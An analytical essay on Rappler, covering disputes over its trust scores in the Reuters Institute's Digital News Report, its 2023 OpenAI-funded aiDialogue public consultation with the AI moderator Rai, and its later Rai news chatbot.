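A fact-check is of little use to people who distrust its publisher, and Rappler has scored poorly in a prominent survey of trust. The survey appears in the annual *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, and covers 15 Philippine news brands. In 2021, 45% of respondents trusted Rappler and 29% distrusted it. The figures were 46% and 32% in 2022, and 47% and 33% in 2023, the lowest trust and the highest distrust on the list that year, according to a hostile column in The Manila Times (2023).

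Mendoza criticised the survey in a June 2022 article for Rappler. The survey ranked ABS-CBN and Rappler among the top five news organisations for online reach but near the bottom for trust. Both had angered the Duterte government and faced heavy disinformation during its six years in power. Trust in ABS-CBN fell from 61% in 2020 to 52% in 2022, while the network was trying to regain its broadcasting franchise. Mendoza argued that low trust can reflect organised attacks on a newsroom rather than poor journalism. She wanted the Institute to find out why people distrusted a brand and whether their reasons concerned accuracy or ethics. She also criticised it for neglecting the influence of Philippine social media personalities, who often attack the mainstream press.

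Her explanation is plausible, but the figures only partly fit it. She says attacks on Rappler peaked during the 2022 election campaign, yet trust in Rappler rose by one percentage point that year. Trust in the Manila Bulletin, a newspaper she doesn't describe as a target, fell from 69% to 66%. Changes this small may be sampling noise. Over two years, though, the share of people who neither trusted nor distrusted Rappler fell from 26% to 20%, and a rise in distrust accounted for most of that drop. Rappler may therefore have become more divisive without losing the people who already trusted it.

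The Reuters Institute mostly agreed with Mendoza about the attacks. Its director, Rasmus Nielsen, wrote in 2022 that it was "false and misleading" to call Rappler the country's least trusted news outlet on the basis of the survey. The survey's list of 15 brands leaves out most Philippine outlets, so a low place on it doesn't establish a national ranking. He described low trust in newsrooms that challenge powerful people as the "cost of courage". In reply to Mendoza's questions, he said the length of the questionnaire forced "tricky trade offs". She accepted that surveys have this limit but suggested that the Institute also use other methods, such as analysis of large data sets.

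In 2023 the Institute examined the connection that Mendoza had said was missing. It found more distrust of news in countries where more people often heard criticism of journalists, and the Philippines was among the top ten such countries. Rappler (2023) reported that Yvonne Chua, who wrote the Philippine part of the report, told ABS-CBN that the correlation there was among the "most disturbing". A correlation between countries can't show that attacks cause distrust, because people who already distrust the news may notice more criticism of it or criticise it more themselves.

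Mendoza acknowledged the new analysis in her 2023 article but objected to the word "criticism", which she considered far too mild for sustained harassment by state-linked propaganda networks. Her main complaint was that the Institute still published scores for individual brands even though it knew people would use them against journalists. She feared the ratings would become self-fulfilling. She pointed to the Global Disinformation Index as an alternative. Its researchers had reviewed Philippine news sites, including Rappler, but told each site its results months in advance and did not publish individual scores.

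The Institute's reply that year addressed Ressa and Rappler and did not name Mendoza. In *How we approached the Digital News Report 2023*, Nielsen defended the method as robust and said that Oxford's rules forbid researchers to leave out inconvenient data. Brand scores also show that many state-controlled broadcasters have large audiences but little trust. Some such organisations had asked the Institute to remove their results, and it had refused. To reduce misuse, the Institute had added more prominent disclaimers and each country's press freedom ranking, and stressed that trust is not the same as trustworthiness.

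Nielsen has the better argument for publishing. If the Institute withheld Rappler's score because enemies might misuse it, it would struggle to refuse the same request from a state broadcaster. The disclosure standards and expert reviews that Mendoza prefers also measure how a newsroom behaves, not what the public thinks of it. But she was right that warnings have limited effect. The Manila Times column mentioned the Institute's caveat about the incomplete list and used the scores against Rappler anyway.

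Trust in Philippine news has since fallen well beyond the newsrooms Mendoza was defending. In 2026, 28% of Philippine respondents said they trusted most news most of the time, down from 38% a year earlier, the steepest fall in any of the 48 markets surveyed. In *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, Chua (2026) links the decline to political divisions, attacks on the media, and a shift towards social media, video creators and AI tools.

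## The 2023 public consultation on rules for AI

In 2023, while Mendoza was disputing what the Reuters Institute's survey measured, she was on a team that tried a different way of collecting opinions. Rappler built aiDialogue, a prototype chat room where an AI moderator led focus groups on rules for AI. OpenAI paid for the experiment.

### OpenAI's call for experiments

OpenAI announced the programme on 25 May 2023. Its nonprofit arm would give ten $100,000 grants for experiments in a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. In such a process, a broadly representative group would exchange opinions, deliberate and reach a decision by a transparent method. The suggested questions were about how AI models behave, including when, if ever, an AI assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice, and whether its answers on subjects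 such as LGBTQ rights should vary with the local culture.

Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October, 14 weeks after the planned selection date. The results would not bind OpenAI, which said the answers mattered less than improvements to the process.

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams.

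OpenAI (2023) lists Rappler's project as "Making AI Transparent and Accountable" and names the team as Gemma B. Mendoza, Gilian Uy, Don Kevin Hapal, Ogoy San Juan and Maria Ressa. Mendoza, then head of digital services, may have led the project, since her name comes first and the names aren't in alphabetical order. But the list doesn't include roles, and Rappler's articles describe the work as the team's, so it is unclear who designed the consultation, wrote the AI moderator's instructions or led the sessions.

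### Why Rappler wanted Filipinos to have a say

Rappler took part because of its experience with social media. It argued that platforms had been secretive and had failed to invest in staff and technology to deal with local concerns. It said the damage was worst in vulnerable democracies of the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), where authoritarian leaders used propaganda networks against journalists and activists. It wanted global AI policy to reflect those countries' experience, including grassroots views.

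This is a good argument for consulting more widely, because people who live with a product's failures often know about problems its makers have missed. Another grant project, Collective Dialogues, developed guidelines with American participants. The guidelines had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, which is impressive agreement for the United States but isn't evidence of what Filipinos would accept.

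The argument has limits, because sessions in one country can't represent the whole Global South. A consultation also doesn't fix the failure Rappler complained about, since a company can listen to warnings and still not hire anyone to act on them.

### How the sessions worked

The team hypothesized that a single format would be inadequate for consulting the public on a technology with such large effects, so it offered several. Participants could join typed discussions with an AI moderator, spoken discussions with a human moderator, or sessions that combined the two. Some took place online and others in person.

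For the typed discussions, Rappler prompted ChatGPT to act as "Rai", a focus group moderator. Rai summarised participants' answers, asked follow-up questions and then suggested rules and policy ideas based on the discussion. Ressa announced aiDialogue at Rappler's Social Good Summit in Metro Manila on 16 September 2023, and the team also tested it on a visit to Iloilo, in the central Philippines. In October, Rappler (2023) invited readers to sign up for two online sessions with Rai, each about 90 minutes long.

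The team transcribed the human-led discussions with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, then used language models to process the typed and spoken material. Rappler described the process as combining the quantitative side of survey research with the depth of focus groups. However, its published findings come from the discussions and include no survey percentages.

Rappler used small private groups of people with shared demographics to produce the first policy ideas. It kept the groups small so that it could trace each idea back to what participants had said, which it hoped would give people more confidence in the process. With a group of eight, for example, a researcher can read the whole discussion and find out who asked for a rule about labelling AI images, which is much harder with thousands of comments.

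Rappler didn't give a separate reason for grouping similar people together. Focus group researchers often do so because participants tend to speak more freely among their peers, though they may also hear fewer opposing views. OpenAI's call described good deliberation as helping people understand one another and reconsider their opinions. A group of similar people is better suited to collecting ideas than to that kind of deliberation.

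The in-person sessions were for people who couldn't easily take part online, and for anyone who preferred talking to typing. The team also wanted to know whether people expressed their views differently in speech and in writing, but didn't give an answer in its published conclusions. OpenAI had said it would favour processes that could run virtually, because they are easier to expand. By meeting people in person, Rappler gave up some scale to reach those an online process would miss. The other projects' experience suggests this was sensible. OpenAI reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide, and some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

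### What the team found

By 19 October 2023, Rappler had held 15 consultations on aiDialogue, four of which combined human and AI moderation. The 15 consultations produced 95 initial policy ideas.

Rappler planned more in-person sessions after that date, but its later figures are hardly any higher. Rappler (2024) reported "over a dozen" consultations from September to November and "at least 95" ideas. Participants came from across the country and various sectors, but neither article includes a total. The 15 sessions would have needed an average of 33 people each to reach OpenAI's target of 500, far too many for a small focus group. The sessions held by October therefore probably fell well short of the target, although people could also register on the site and chat with Rai.

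Neither article quotes any of the 95 ideas, so it is hard to judge whether the model drafted 95 distinct proposals or many versions of a few. Rappler names only one theme, transparency, which it says was among participants' main concerns. Rappler took the total as evidence that language models can process and combine the views of different groups, but the number is weak evidence of quality because a model can produce as many ideas as it is asked for. It would have been more informative to ask participants whether the drafts matched what they meant, or to have researchers summarise the same discussions independently.

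The team found that the models of 2023 struggled to write "enforceable constitutional policy ideas". "Constitutional" here probably refers to a written set of principles for an AI model to follow. Rappler concluded that human experts would have to add detail and nuance. The models may not have been the only problem, because Rappler described the central question both as how AI systems should behave and as how AI should be governed. A rule about a chatbot's answers and a law about the company that makes it need different wording and different enforcers, and a human drafter would also have trouble writing both from one 90-minute discussion.

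More participants found the human-moderated sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and felt heard in them. They also recognised that an AI moderator could reach more people. Rappler called this initial feedback and gave no percentages. If the four combined sessions were the only ones with a human moderator, few participants could compare the two directly. The preference is plausible, but it concerns a 2023 text chatbot and isn't a good guide to how people would react to a current AI moderator.

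The most useful finding was that Whisper made transcription errors that significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major Philippine languages. Rappler gave no examples, but the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Assessment of Whisper AI as a Tagalog Language Transcription Tool* (2023) describes similar mistakes. Whisper dropped a consonant from the Tagalog phrase for "until now", which left "ayon", a word that expresses approval. It also sometimes repeated the same text for minutes at a time.

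In a consultation, an error like the first could turn a remark about timing into agreement with a policy. Tracing the policy idea back to the transcript wouldn't catch the mistake, because the transcript itself would be wrong. Someone would have to listen to the recording. The errors also affected the spoken sessions, which participants trusted more and which best suited people uncomfortable with technology.

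Whisper's performance in 2023 doesn't show how well newer software handles these languages. Still, Chua, Burce and colleagues, who later worked on recognising the speech of Tagalog-speaking children, also said that accurate systems for Philippine languages were scarce.

### Opinion and manipulation

The consultation tested a process. It could show whether people would talk to an AI moderator, whether a model could turn the discussion into draft rules, and where the process broke down. It can't measure Philippine opinion, because at least some participants chose to sign up through Rappler's website, and Rappler readers who will spend an evening discussing AI policy are unlikely to be typical. Even a complete list of the 95 ideas wouldn't show what share of Filipinos supported any of them.

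Rappler also warned that a larger online consultation might not measure opinion either. It said disinformation networks had already manipulated online civic spaces, so even a survey might measure only the effects of that manipulation. Mendoza had made much the same argument about the trust scores in the *Digital News Report*.

The warning covers both fake accounts and real people who sincerely repeat propaganda, but the design deals only with fake accounts. Small private groups make it harder for these accounts to flood a discussion, and meeting in person makes it harder still. The online sessions were more exposed, since an organised group could have answered the public invitation. No entry check excludes real people who believe the propaganda they repeat. If organisers discount their views, they replace the participants' judgement with their own, and a process that does this often is no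 longer very democratic. Organisers can more safely publish how they recruited each group and check whether open sessions produce different ideas from invited ones.

### What OpenAI did with the ten projects

In January 2024 OpenAI published the teams' code, summaries of their projects, and a list of lessons that included Rappler's finding about Whisper. It also formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. The team had two members when VentureBeat interviewed them for *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*.

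The clearest result came in August 2025 with OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes to the document, postponed others and rejected the rest.

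The study collected public input that had some effect on the rules, which is more than the 2023 grants promised. But its method had little in common with Rappler's. Participants judged prepared answers without discussing them with anyone. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English, which excluded many of the people Rappler had tried to include. OpenAI's account doesn't mention the ten grant projects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's public feedback mechanisms.

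The project did not lead to a lasting partnership for Rappler. In an undated DW Akademie interview, *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, Hapal said the team had many conversations with OpenAI but "nothing concrete" came of them. He was asked about Rappler's appeal to big technology companies, so he probably meant business deals rather than the consultation's effect on policy.

Two years after the experiment, Mendoza was harsher. In *Confronting journalism's Oppenheimer moment*, she wrote that OpenAI had paid only a handful of publishers, none from the Global South, and that ChatGPT used Rappler's stories despite the site's restrictions on AI scraping (Mendoza, 2025). As an example, she said ChatGPT had summarised in detail a student journalist's investigation of a political dynasty's advertising. She inferred from its instant response that it had the whole article stored. The speed alone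 doesn't establish that, because a chatbot can also retrieve a page quickly through a search index, but either method would have used Rappler's reporting without payment.

### Rai since 2023

Rappler later used aiDialogue for other subjects. Hapal told DW Akademie that local governments had used it to consult residents and had then drawn up policies, but he didn't name the governments or the policies. He also said Rappler had earned money from AI-powered market research. According to MEXC's *Rappler among 12 global publishers awarded AI innovation grant* (2026), a repost of a Rappler article, Rai also moderated discussions about car-free cities.

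Most readers now know Rai as a chatbot on Rappler's mobile app that answers questions about the news. Rappler gave the chatbot that name in October 2024. The repost dates it to 2023, apparently because it treats the moderator and the chatbot as one product, but Rappler's user guide calls them "vastly different". The chatbot can run on different companies' language models and uses a method called GraphRAG, which looks up relevant material in Rappler's archive and in a knowledge graph, a database of connections between people, places and events. The model then writes an answer from that material.

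Mendoza's part in the chatbot is better documented than her part in the consultation. In her 2025 essay, she lists the chatbot among the systems she has helped design and develop with Rappler's technology and data teams. She told GIJN for *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* that a central purpose was to get readers to download the app, since social media had "deprioritized news". The chatbot draws on election data and more than 400,000 stories, including Newsbreak's. She said its guardrails let it answer "I don't know".

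Restricting a chatbot to one archive reduces the risk of invented facts but doesn't guarantee a complete answer. Latanya Sweeney, who heads a technology lab at Harvard, told GIJN that answers may be skewed if a newsroom has covered only one side of a topic. Rai is supposed to take in new stories every 15 minutes, but a fault once kept them out for several weeks.

In February 2026 Rappler won a place in the JournalismAI Innovation Challenge, a Google-supported programme, to build an "Intelligent Reader Assistant". In *Why readers leave (and what we're building about it)*, Hapal explains that Rai waits for readers to ask a question, while the new assistant will put background information on the article page without being asked.
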